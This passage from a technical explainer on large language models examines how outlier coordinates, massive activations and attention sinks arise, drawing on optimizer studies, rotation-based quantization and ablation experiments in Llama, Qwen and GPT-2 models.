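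This equation also shows why similarity can't explain the alignment by itself. A rotation leaves the inner products between token vectors unchanged, so S stays the same and only the split of the total between K and C changes. Similar token vectors make high kurtosis possible, but something else must determine whether it appears along the axes.

He and colleagues' optimizer experiments again point to Adam's rescaling. They tested SOAP, which runs AdamW in a rotated basis and then rotates the step back. Unlike OrthoAdam, SOAP derives its rotation from the gradients, using statistics from an earlier optimizer called Shampoo. These are the results for OPT models with 125 million parameters, all with the same peak learning rate:

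| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Either change alone removes most of the excess kurtosis, and both together remove nearly all of it. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that rescale each weight separately.

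They also trained models with 7 billion parameters, just above the size at which Dettmers and colleagues found systematic outliers. The standard pre-norm model had an average kurtosis above 600, while the Outlier Protected model stayed below 10 and reached a similar loss. Both used AdamW, so the comparison supports the architectural change but doesn't test SOAP at that size. Training was short, at 6 billion tokens. Raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which weakens its rescaling of small gradients, also kept the pre-norm model's kurtosis below 10, but it slowed training considerably.

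### Muon and the limits of changing the optimizer

Muon is a newer optimizer that avoids rescaling individual weights. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes it, Muon keeps a running sum M of the gradients for each weight matrix and equalizes the size of the update across that matrix's singular directions:

> M = U · Σ · Vᵀ
>
> W ← W − η · U · Vᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices, and Σ contains the strength of the update in each direction. If a rotation R turns M into RM, U becomes RU and the step becomes RUVᵀ. Muon's update therefore rotates with the weights, as SGD's does.

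If Adam's rescaling were the only cause, Muon should eliminate the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that it doesn't. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3:

| Recipe | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
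| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon throughout, including the embeddings | 361.35 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 |

The embeddings are the starting vectors that the model looks up for each token. Developers often train them with Adam even when they use Muon elsewhere, partly because Muon takes a lot of compute on a matrix as large as the embedding matrix. In this experiment, replacing Adam everywhere except the embeddings lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%.

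The full recipe adds two changes to Muon. It uses one normalization scale for all coordinates, and inserts a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the final prediction, so that outliers from the embeddings can spread over many coordinates. Developers can merge these matrices into the neighbouring weights after training. The changes work much better together, since two intermediate recipes had excess kurtosis of 66.69 and 703.23.

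Park and colleagues also trained a 1.4B model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens. Training took only about 2% longer than with Adam, and the model remained free of such outliers. This is strong evidence that long training doesn't inevitably produce them, at least at this size. It is weaker evidence about Adam's role, and *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the optimizer's effect must be separated from that of the architectural changes. The 100-billion-token comparison doesn't include a model that combines Adam with both architectural changes, which would help to show whether Muon is necessary.

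Changing the optimizer after pretraining seems to have little effect. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks. Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were effectively tied.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers and compared the largest activation with the median near the end of the network. Muon gave the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, even though Shampoo also works in a rotated basis. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different architectures and measured outliers in different places. He and colleagues rarely saw the most extreme outliers in the final layers.

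A low ratio didn't protect the models from quantization either. Vlassis and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of several 1.5B models, all with the same loss, to 4 bits. Afterwards, average accuracy on three tests was 63.9% with Shampoo, 62.5% with AdamW and only 47.8% with Muon. They explain that the ratio reflects the error in a single layer, while the damage to the model depends on how errors accumulate and spread through later layers. Quantization damage is therefore an unreliable way to compare outliers between optimizers.

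Replacing Adam with SGD nearly eliminates the outliers in small models, which is strong evidence that Adam helps to align outliers with the axes. But Adam isn't sufficient, because the Outlier Protected block has few outliers when trained with AdamW. The results for Muon and for OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax make it doubtful that Adam is always necessary.

### Rotating a finished model

If the axes of the residual stream are statistically but not functionally privileged, changing them doesn't affect a trained model's predictions, so engineers can choose axes that make the activations easier to quantize. *QuaRot* does this with a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The rotation spreads a value of size m on one coordinate across all of them, adding m/√d or −m/√d to each.

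Most of this rotation adds no computation when the model runs, because QuaRot merges it into the weight matrices beforehand. QuaRot can't do the same inside a feed-forward block, because the nonlinear function there acts on individual entries. Instead, it applies an extra Hadamard transform just before W_down while the model runs, and merges the inverse into W_down.

With all matrix multiplications in 4 bits, QuaRot raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-70B by at most 0.47 and kept 99% of its zero-shot performance. This shows that a model can keep its abilities when its outliers are moved off their coordinates, as Anthropic's rotation test found in a model 1/350 the size.

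Later methods choose the rotation more carefully. *DFRot* (2024) describes two, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, that learn their rotations through optimization. Every rotation gives the same predictions before rounding, but different rotations produce different rounding errors.

Rotation can spread an outlier across coordinates, but it leaves the length of each token's vector unchanged. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a value of 2,622 in a vector of 4,096 coordinates. A Hadamard rotation spreads it into contributions of about 41 on every coordinate (2,622 divided by √4,096, which is 64). No single coordinate then stands out within that token, but its vector is still far longer than those of ordinary tokens, whose typical values are around 0.2.

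If all tokens shared one 8-bit scale, a maximum of 41 after rotation would give a step of about 0.32, and magnitudes below 0.16 would round to zero. This cut-off is much lower than the 10.3 before rotation, but it still removes many ordinary values. Giving each token its own scale would preserve these values in other tokens, but small values in the spike token itself would still be lost. *DFRot* therefore treats massive activations as a separate problem in rotated models.

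## How a massive activation is made and becomes an attention sink

The choice of optimizer and normalization helps explain why outliers line up with single coordinates, but not how one value can jump from ordinary to several thousand in a single step, or why this happens at the first token and few others. Researchers have traced the process inside trained models, and LLaMA2-7B is the best-documented case.

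### From layer 2 to layer 31

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The first token and the first full stop or line break start with values of ordinary size, but the feed-forward block of layer 2 then adds huge values to two of their coordinates, 1415 and 2533. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured averages of 2,557 for the larger value and −1,507 for the smaller one.

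The residual stream then carries these values forward until a later block cancels them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the blocks in between typically add values to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the massive activations stay almost constant for most of the network. The feed-forward block of layer 31 then cancels them by adding values of matching size and opposite sign.

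The same rise, plateau and fall occurs in other models:

| Model | Layers | Blocks that write | Blocks that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Feed-forward 2 | Feed-forward 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Feed-forward 4 | Feed-forward 39, attention 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Feed-forward 4 and 5 | Feed-forward 27, attention 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Feed-forward 5 | Feed-forward 45, 46 and 47, attention 48 |
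| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Feed-forward 7 | Feed-forward 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Feed-forward 7 | Attention 40 |

One or two early feed-forward blocks always write the massive activation. How it is cancelled varies more, and in Qwen3 14B an attention block does it alone. Massive activations can also reappear after being cancelled. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report this at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, and they have no explanation for it.

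### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the jump by the way a feed-forward block multiplies two functions of its input. Let x be the normalized input, aᵢ and bᵢ the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and c(k, i) the entry of W_down that connects expanded entry i to output coordinate k. Then

> F(x)ₖ = Σᵢ c(k, i) · SiLU(aᵢ · x) · (bᵢ · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. In LLaMA2-7B, the researchers compared the gate values of spike tokens before and after SiLU, in the blocks that write and cancel massive activations. Both the direction and the length of the vector stayed roughly the same. If SiLU does almost nothing, it can be left out:

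> F(x)ₖ ≈ Σᵢ c(k, i) · (aᵢ · x) · (bᵢ · x) = xᵀ · Sₖ · x

This is a quadratic form, in which every term multiplies two entries of the input. The weights alone determine the symmetric matrix Sₖ. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the quadratic form adds up the squared component of x along each one, multiplied by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. With s as its eigenvector, scaled to length 1,

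> F(x)ₖ ≈ λ · (s · x)²

The normalized input has length √d once the gains have moved into the weights, so s · x = √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. Therefore

> F(x)ₖ ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

(The published derivation ends with λ · √d · cos θ, which must be a slip, because the line before it contains the square.)

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the squared cosine between s and a random direction averages 1/4,096, which gives an output of about λ. An input whose cosine with s is 0.8 gives 4,096 × 0.64 × λ, or about 2,621λ. The block can therefore barely change nearly all tokens and still produce a very large value for the few that point towards s.

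The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they become massive together. Their values are λ₁ · d · cos²θ and λ₂ · d · cos²θ, so the ratio between them is λ₁ / λ₂ for every token. If only cos²θ varies between texts, both values should vary by the same percentage. Measurements in LLaMA2-7B closely match this prediction. The standard deviations across 100 texts are 141 for the larger value and 83 for the smaller, and each is 5.5% of its average.

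The weights of LLaMA2-7B provide further evidence. The quadratic forms with exceptionally large weights belong to the massive coordinates and occur only in the blocks that write or cancel massive activations. Within these forms, W_down has a few abnormally large entries c(k, i), and the matching rows aᵢ and bᵢ point in nearly the same direction. When two rows are parallel, (aᵢ · x)(bᵢ · x) is a constant times a square, so it has the same sign for every input, and a single direction dominates the result.

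The amplifier produces massive activations efficiently, but it isn't necessary. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with other feed-forward designs, and those models developed them too.

### Why the first token sets it off

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested which tokens trigger the amplifier by placing each vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Over 98% of the items became spike tokens in every model, including 31,887 of the 32,000 in LLaMA2-7B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Items that became spike tokens at the start rarely did so at later positions.

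The first token is special because it can attend only to itself. The softmax has one score to work with, so the weight is exactly 1 in every head, whatever the query and key are. With W_V and W_O for a head's value and output matrices, the attention block computes

> attention output = (sum over heads of W_O · W_V) · x

The matrix in brackets is the same for every text. For a later token, the output also mixes in the values of earlier tokens, which depend on the text. Training can therefore shape the early attention blocks so that this matrix pushes a token towards s, and the push is at full strength only when the token attends to nothing but itself.

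This explains how a model can treat the first position differently, but not why the matrix sends so many different words towards s. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens still differ at this stage, before layer 2's feed-forward block, and become nearly identical only after it.

Full stops and line breaks reach s in much the same way as the first token. Their starting vectors are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains, so RMSNorm multiplies their largest entries by its largest gains, and the normalized vector is unusually long. Many early heads then give most of the delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, regardless of the preceding text, so its attention output is close to the fixed matrix times its own vector. However, this reasoning should apply to every full stop, so it doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break in a text becomes a spike token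 in LLaMA2-7B.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) describes an example from Mistral-7B that fits this pattern less well. The first delimiter had massive activations, but the opening word did not. With the model's start-of-text marker placed at the front, the marker had them instead of the delimiter. With the marker inserted after the delimiter, both had them. In this model, a token's identity can therefore matter as well as its position. In LLaMA2, the starting position triggers massive activations, but the marker itself does not.

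Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest plausible reasons why training might favor these tokens, but they didn't test them. The first token is the only one that every other token can see, and delimiters carry little meaning that a huge value could overwrite. The few layers before the jump would give the model time to pass on whatever meaning the token has.

### How normalization makes spike tokens alike

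The next attention block doesn't see the massive values directly, because it receives a normalized vector. Suppose a spike token has 4,096 coordinates, with one entry of 2,600, one of −1,500 and all the others at 0.5. Its root-mean-square size is

> √((2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.5²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.9

Leaving out the gains, RMSNorm divides every entry by this number:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
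| First massive coordinate | 2,600 | 55.4 |
| Second massive coordinate | −1,500 | −32.0 |
| Each other coordinate | 0.5 | 0.011 |

After this step, no entry can exceed √4,096 = 64 in magnitude, however large it was before. The small entries, though, are now close to zero. In an ordinary token where every entry had magnitude 0.5, each would come out with magnitude 1, about 94 times larger than the small entries in the spike token.

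Any information about which word the token was must be mainly in the 4,094 small entries, which together make up only about 0.01% of the vector's squared length. If another spike token had the same two massive values but the opposite sign on every small entry, the cosine similarity between the two vectors would still be 0.9998.

Tokens can have massive values of different sizes and still have similar vectors after normalization. Normalization removes any common factor, so only the ratio between a token's massive values matters, and the shared direction s keeps that ratio nearly constant across tokens. Each coordinate's gain is the same at every token, so the gains don't undo the similarity.

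Sun, Chen and colleagues saw this in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, right after the massive activations appear. The normalized vectors of the two spike tokens each had two distinct non-zero entries.

The near-constant vector also lets an attention block cancel a massive activation, as in Qwen3 14B. The first token attends only to itself, so the block applies a fixed matrix to a nearly fixed vector and can produce the same large negative correction in every text.

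### How a fixed key wins the softmax

In the example above, only two columns of a head's key matrix matter much for the spike token's key. If K₁ and K₂ are the columns that read the two massive coordinates, then

> key of a spike token ≈ 55.4 · K₁ − 32.0 · K₂

Both columns are parameters of the model, so the key is nearly the same in every text. An ordinary token's key combines thousands of columns in proportions that depend on the text. During training, a head can therefore learn queries that match the fixed key better than they match most other keys. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their position, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues leave out for simplicity. The first token's position never changes, but a delimiter's does.)

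A moderate advantage in score can give one token most of the attention. Suppose the spike token has a score of 4 and 1,000 other tokens each have a score of −4:

> e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1,000 · e⁻⁴) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 18.3) ≈ 0.75

The sink gets 75% of the attention, and each of the others gets about 0.025%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the gap Δ between the sink and the others matters. With n other tokens at equal scores, the sink's share is

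> 1 / (1 + n · e^(−Δ))

With a gap of 4 instead of 8, the sink would get 5% of the attention among 1,000 tokens. With a gap of 8 and 4,000 other tokens, it would get 43%. A sink therefore needs a larger gap in longer texts to keep its share.

Measured scores show the same pattern. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads in a layer in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Phi-2. Spike tokens had slightly positive scores, while most scores between other tokens were negative.

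Not every head has a sink, even though all heads in a layer receive the same normalized vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that the difference lies in the queries. In heads with a sink, but not in others, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The softmax arithmetic supports this explanation better than their illustration does, because the illustration shows only one head of each kind and uses t-SNE, a method that flattens many dimensions into a plane and can distort distances.

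### Massive weights and super weights

Oh and colleagues traced the same process to specific weights in Llama-3-8B. They found that the huge values first appear inside the feed-forward block of layer 2, in the expanded vector that W_down then brings back to normal width. They use the term "top-k massive weights" for the rows of W_gate and W_up that produce this vector's k largest entries.

For k = 5, this is five rows from each matrix with 4,096 weights per row. The total is 40,960 weights, or about 0.0005% of the model. Oh and colleagues first set these rows to zero. In a second test they did the reverse, keeping the five rows and zeroing every other row of the same two matrices. The table gives average perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five tests:

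| Model | Intact | Top five zeroed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.22 / 73.0% | 122.74 / 39.4% | 20.95 / 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.43 / 80.1% | 7,707.05 / 38.9% | 6.89 / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.61 / 81.3% | 1,134.77 / 38.1% | 5.81 / 76.4% |

Zeroing five rows does far more damage than zeroing all the others. Producing the massive activation therefore seems to be the most important thing this block does, and the model can lose most of the block's other work with only modest damage. Oh and colleagues conclude that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights, but their experiment covers only two matrices in one early layer, so it doesn't show that these weights matter more than weights in other layers.

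The dependence also varies between model families. Zeroing the top three already hurts Llama models of every size tested. In Mixtral, each layer has eight alternative feed-forward networks and a router that chooses between them. The router in layer 2 sends the start-of-text marker almost entirely to one network. Zeroing 50 rows of each matrix in that network reduced performance considerably but didn't break the model completely. Even zeroing both matrices barely changed Gemma 2, which has extra normalization at the output of each block and, according to Oh and colleagues, no attention sinks.

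The related term "super weights" comes from a 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that highly aligned weights can produce massive activations, and they say their own evidence of large W_down entries and nearly parallel rows is consistent with it. In the amplifier formula, the massive weights are the rows aᵢ and bᵢ that react to s, and the large entries c(k, i) determine which output coordinates receive the result.

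### A single gating coordinate

The amplifier account rests on a close look at LLaMA2-7B, and Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, question whether it applies elsewhere. They repeated the SiLU comparison at the first token of random sequences in six models. If SiLU did nothing, the cosine similarity and the length ratio in this table would both be 1:

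| Model | Layer that writes | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Gating coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately meets the assumption. They don't give a cut-off, and DeepSeek-R1-8B comes fairly close too, but the assumption clearly fails for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

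However, this test is stricter than the amplifier requires, because it compares thousands of expanded entries at once, while the massive activation may depend on only a few. SiLU could switch off most of the entries, which would lower both measures, and still leave the important ones almost unchanged.

Mao and colleagues propose that one coordinate of the normalized input controls the jump. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is coordinate 894. In one example, it was 8.8 at the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. At the other four tokens, it stayed between about −0.8 and 1.0.

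To test whether coordinate 894 is the trigger, they fed the block random vectors in which a few entries were much larger than the rest. Swapping the largest entry into coordinate 894 produced massive activations in the output, while swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none. Using vectors with a larger top entry raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

The mathematics is close to that of the amplifier. Suppose input coordinate i has the value z, and the other inputs stay fixed as z grows. SiLU switches off each expanded entry j whose gate weight for coordinate i is negative, and becomes nearly linear for each entry whose gate weight is positive. The output approaches

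> F(x) ≈ z² · Σⱼ αⱼ · ωⱼ

Here ωⱼ is column j of W_down scaled to length 1. The coefficient αⱼ is the product of the gate weight, the up weight and the column's length, or zero if the gate weight isn't positive. For coordinate 894, column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. The output is therefore almost exactly z² times one fixed column, which has a few entries far larger than the others. In the other five models, two or three columns of similar shape dominate the output. In some models, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gating coordinate has to be strongly negative instead.

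In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the trigger. If s points along coordinate 894, then s · x is the value of that coordinate, and the formulas agree. The accounts differ in how many coordinates make up the trigger and in whether SiLU must be nearly linear for the whole vector or only for the entries that matter.

A last experiment makes it harder to attribute the sink to a single trigger. Mao and colleagues changed coordinate 894 at the first token in ten ordinary sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share was 89% at the original value of about 8.8 and stayed near that level for every value down to −2.5, so setting the coordinate to zero left the sink in place. At −7.5 and below, the share fell to about 46%.

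The coordinate can therefore weaken the sink when it is strongly negative, but the sink doesn't need it to be large and positive. Other coordinates must be able to keep the token distinctive. Some of the remaining 46% would occur without a sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to. With even attention in a ten-token sentence, the first token would still receive 29% on average. The sink experiment covers only LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the researchers don't explain why a particular coordinate takes on this role during training.

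### One layer or several

Shi and colleagues attribute the massive activations to a single layer in each model and give a larger role to the normalization inside it. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block gives the first token an output vector with a much larger norm than those of other tokens, and most of the difference is in coordinates with large gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies this vector. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, in which the gains are part of the weights.

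With only the RMSNorm in layer 7 removed, massive activations still appeared and persisted, but they were much smaller. With only the feed-forward block removed, elevated values still appeared at the first token in intermediate layers, then faded in deeper ones. These results support the claim that the feed-forward block is the main cause, but other layers must also be able to produce large values, at least in a weaker form.

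The claim that a single layer writes the massive activation conflicts with the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues for Qwen2.5 7B, which list two writing blocks, in layers 4 and 5. Shi and colleagues list only layer 4. The studies may differ in what they count as a significant contribution. The discrepancy is larger for Llama-3.1-8B and related models. Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but Mao and colleagues place it at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B further. Oh and colleagues also find it at layer 2 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

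The accounts disagree more seriously about whether attention sinks depend on massive activations. Shi and colleagues treat sinks as a consequence of the nearly constant vectors that massive activations create, and argue against attributing them to the softmax. When they masked the coordinates with the largest gains in the first token's input to attention, the sink weakened but didn't disappear.

The order of events is less clear in Shi and colleagues' own attention maps, where Qwen3-4B already has a sink in the attention block of layer 7, before the feed-forward block writes the massive activation. They suggest that the first token's vector has already settled into a fixed direction by then, and that the feed-forward block only enlarges it. If so, a fixed direction can be enough to start a sink without the huge value. This fits better with the view of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained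 models that keep their sinks even when massive activations are largely suppressed.

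## The case that models need them

Many researchers believe that outliers are useful to the models that have them. They propose two related uses for massive activations and attention sinks. The spike tokens could supply a constant that all later tokens can read, and could give attention heads a harmless place to put weight when nothing in the text is relevant. The leading proposal for outlier dimensions instead concerns word frequency. Most of the evidence comes from removing outliers from trained models and measuring the damage.

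### Setting four values to zero

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They interrupted each model at the layer where its massive activations first appear, overwrote those few values, and let the rest of the computation continue as usual. In one version they set the values to zero, and in the other they set them to their averages over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge:

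| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

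Zeroing four values out of millions gave LLaMA2-7B an infinite perplexity, which presumably means that the number was too large for the computer to represent. Guessing would average about 40% on these tests, because three offer two options and the other two usually offer four, so both models lost essentially all their ability. Zeroing the same number of values near the median did no damage, but those values were already close to zero.

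Setting massive activations to their average values erases any differences between texts, and the models perform just as well. The bias b in y = Wx + b is similar, because it is the same for every input x, but the layer's output would be wrong without it. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as fixed but important biases.

Normalization makes the second result less surprising. The two large values in LLaMA2-7B keep nearly the same ratio in every text, and RMSNorm removes their common scale, so replacing them with their averages barely changes what the next block receives, while zeroing them changes it completely. For the earlier example token, with values of 2,600 and −1,500, zeroing both would make the other entries about 94 times larger after normalization. Some of the damage from zeroing may come from these enlarged entries, not only from the loss of the constant.

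The vision model CLIP ViT-L gave similar results. The researchers also tested DINOv2 models with "registers", extra learned tokens that earlier researchers thought might collect information about the whole image. Replacing every register's vector with its average, in every layer, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. If the registers had held important information about particular images, accuracy would have dropped more.

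### Giving each head an explicit bias

To see how the constant reaches other tokens, Sun, Chen and colleagues split each head's output for token t into two parts, with C for the set of spike tokens:

> output(t) = Σ(j in C) a(t, j) · v(j) + Σ(j not in C) a(t, j) · v(j)

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tested LLaMA2-7B on the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the massive activations occur at "Summer" and the first full stop. The part of the attention output that comes from these two tokens was nearly identical for all later tokens. Within a given layer, it was also very similar across four other prompts. Tokens with massive activations therefore add an almost constant vector to the attention output.

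If models develop massive activations to obtain this constant, supplying it directly should make them unnecessary. The researchers gave each head a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ that belong to no token:

> a(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) / [exp(q(t)·k′ / √d_head) + exp(s(t, 1)) + … + exp(s(t, t))]

The weights on the real tokens can now sum to less than one, and the remainder goes to v′. Three small GPT-2 models were each trained on about 2 billion tokens: a standard model, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with these explicit biases. Only the third had no massive activations. Most of its attention went to the extra key and value, even in the first layer.

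All three models reached the same validation score of 3.04. (The paper calls this a perplexity, but it is more likely the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.)

This experiment is better evidence for the bias account than the zeroing test, because the model could adapt to the change throughout training. But three other designs failed to eliminate massive activations. The first only gave unused attention an outlet, by fixing k′ and v′ at zero, which is the same as softmax-1. The second only added a learned constant to the attention output, without a matching key. The third added an extra learned entry to every query and key.

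This experiment used only a small GPT-2, so the result may not hold for larger models. It also narrows the claim that models need massive activations, because the model with explicit biases performed just as well without them. This suggests that models need the bias, and that a huge value at the first token is only one way to produce it.

### A way for a head to do nothing

An attention head with no relevant token to attend to could do harm by averaging the values of unrelated tokens. It can avoid this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual-stream vector is much longer. The short key still attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

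For example, suppose the sink receives 90% of a head's attention and has a value vector of length 0.1, while the other value vectors have length 1. The head's output can then be no longer than 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, compared with up to 1 without a sink. Adding this small output to the token's vector in the residual stream leaves the vector nearly the same.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start-of-text marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. They compare the head to an "if-else" statement.

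This account and the bias account agree if the constant is small. But softmax-1 did not eliminate massive activations in the small GPT-2, as it should have if heads only needed a way to do nothing.

OpenAI built a similar outlet into gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, each head's softmax has one extra learned number b, which adds exp(b) to the denominator where softmax-1 adds a fixed 1. This suggests that OpenAI's engineers considered the outlet worthwhile, but it isn't evidence from a controlled comparison.

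### Discarding the first tokens

The first evidence that models depend on their sinks came from an attempt to save memory. When generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. An obvious way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model that keeps only the latest tokens fails as soon as the first tokens drop out. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

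Losing the sink is so disruptive because the softmax divides by a sum that includes it. In the earlier example, the sink contributed 54.6 to a denominator of 72.9. Without it, the denominator falls to 18.3, and the weight on every other token grows to about four times its previous value. A head that was almost inactive now adds a large average of unrelated values to the residual stream.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues built a method called StreamingLLM on this finding. It always keeps the first few tokens, and it remained stable on texts of up to 4 million tokens, although the model can still use only the tokens the method has kept.

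How much a model depends on the first tokens varies enormously:

| Model | Perplexity, first four tokens kept | Perplexity, first four tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 12.12 | 17.90 |
| Pythia-12B | 12.09 | 21.62 |
| MPT-7B | 14.99 | 460.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.59 | 3,359.95 |

All four models get worse, but Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B remain usable.

### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

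Barbero and colleagues give a more general reason why sinks might be useful. Attention averages information from different tokens. If a model repeats this in many layers, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that later layers can't tell them apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. An inactive head doesn't mix anything, so sinks should slow this down.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to the starting vector of token i affects the final vector of token j. Information can travel from i to j along many paths, moving between tokens in some layers and staying put in others. They prove that

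> effect of i on j ≤ C^L × (sum over all paths of the product of the attention weights along the path)

Here L is the number of layers and C is a constant that limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. The weights are summed over heads, with a small extra term for staying at the same token. If sinks take 80% of the attention in every head, each step between two other tokens keeps 20% of its weight. A path with three such steps contributes at most 0.2³, or 0.8%, of what it would contribute without sinks.

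The bound allows more mixing in larger models and with longer texts, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in both cases. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the actual amount of mixing could be much smaller. The proof also leaves out normalization and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would normally change them too.

One test of the theory in Gemma 7B changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare. The change spread much further through the model's vectors without the start-of-text marker. This fits the theory, but removing the marker may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

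To test the effect of text length, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common in models trained on longer sequences. The effect of model size comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, where they counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average:

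| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

(The paper's introduction describes the last result as almost 80% of the attention, but the table counts heads.)

Most of the increase occurs between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The number of active heads, those without a strong sink, also rises, from about 550 in the smallest model to about 3,500 in the largest. The results for these three models match the prediction, but Gu and colleagues found no consistent trend with size in several other model families.

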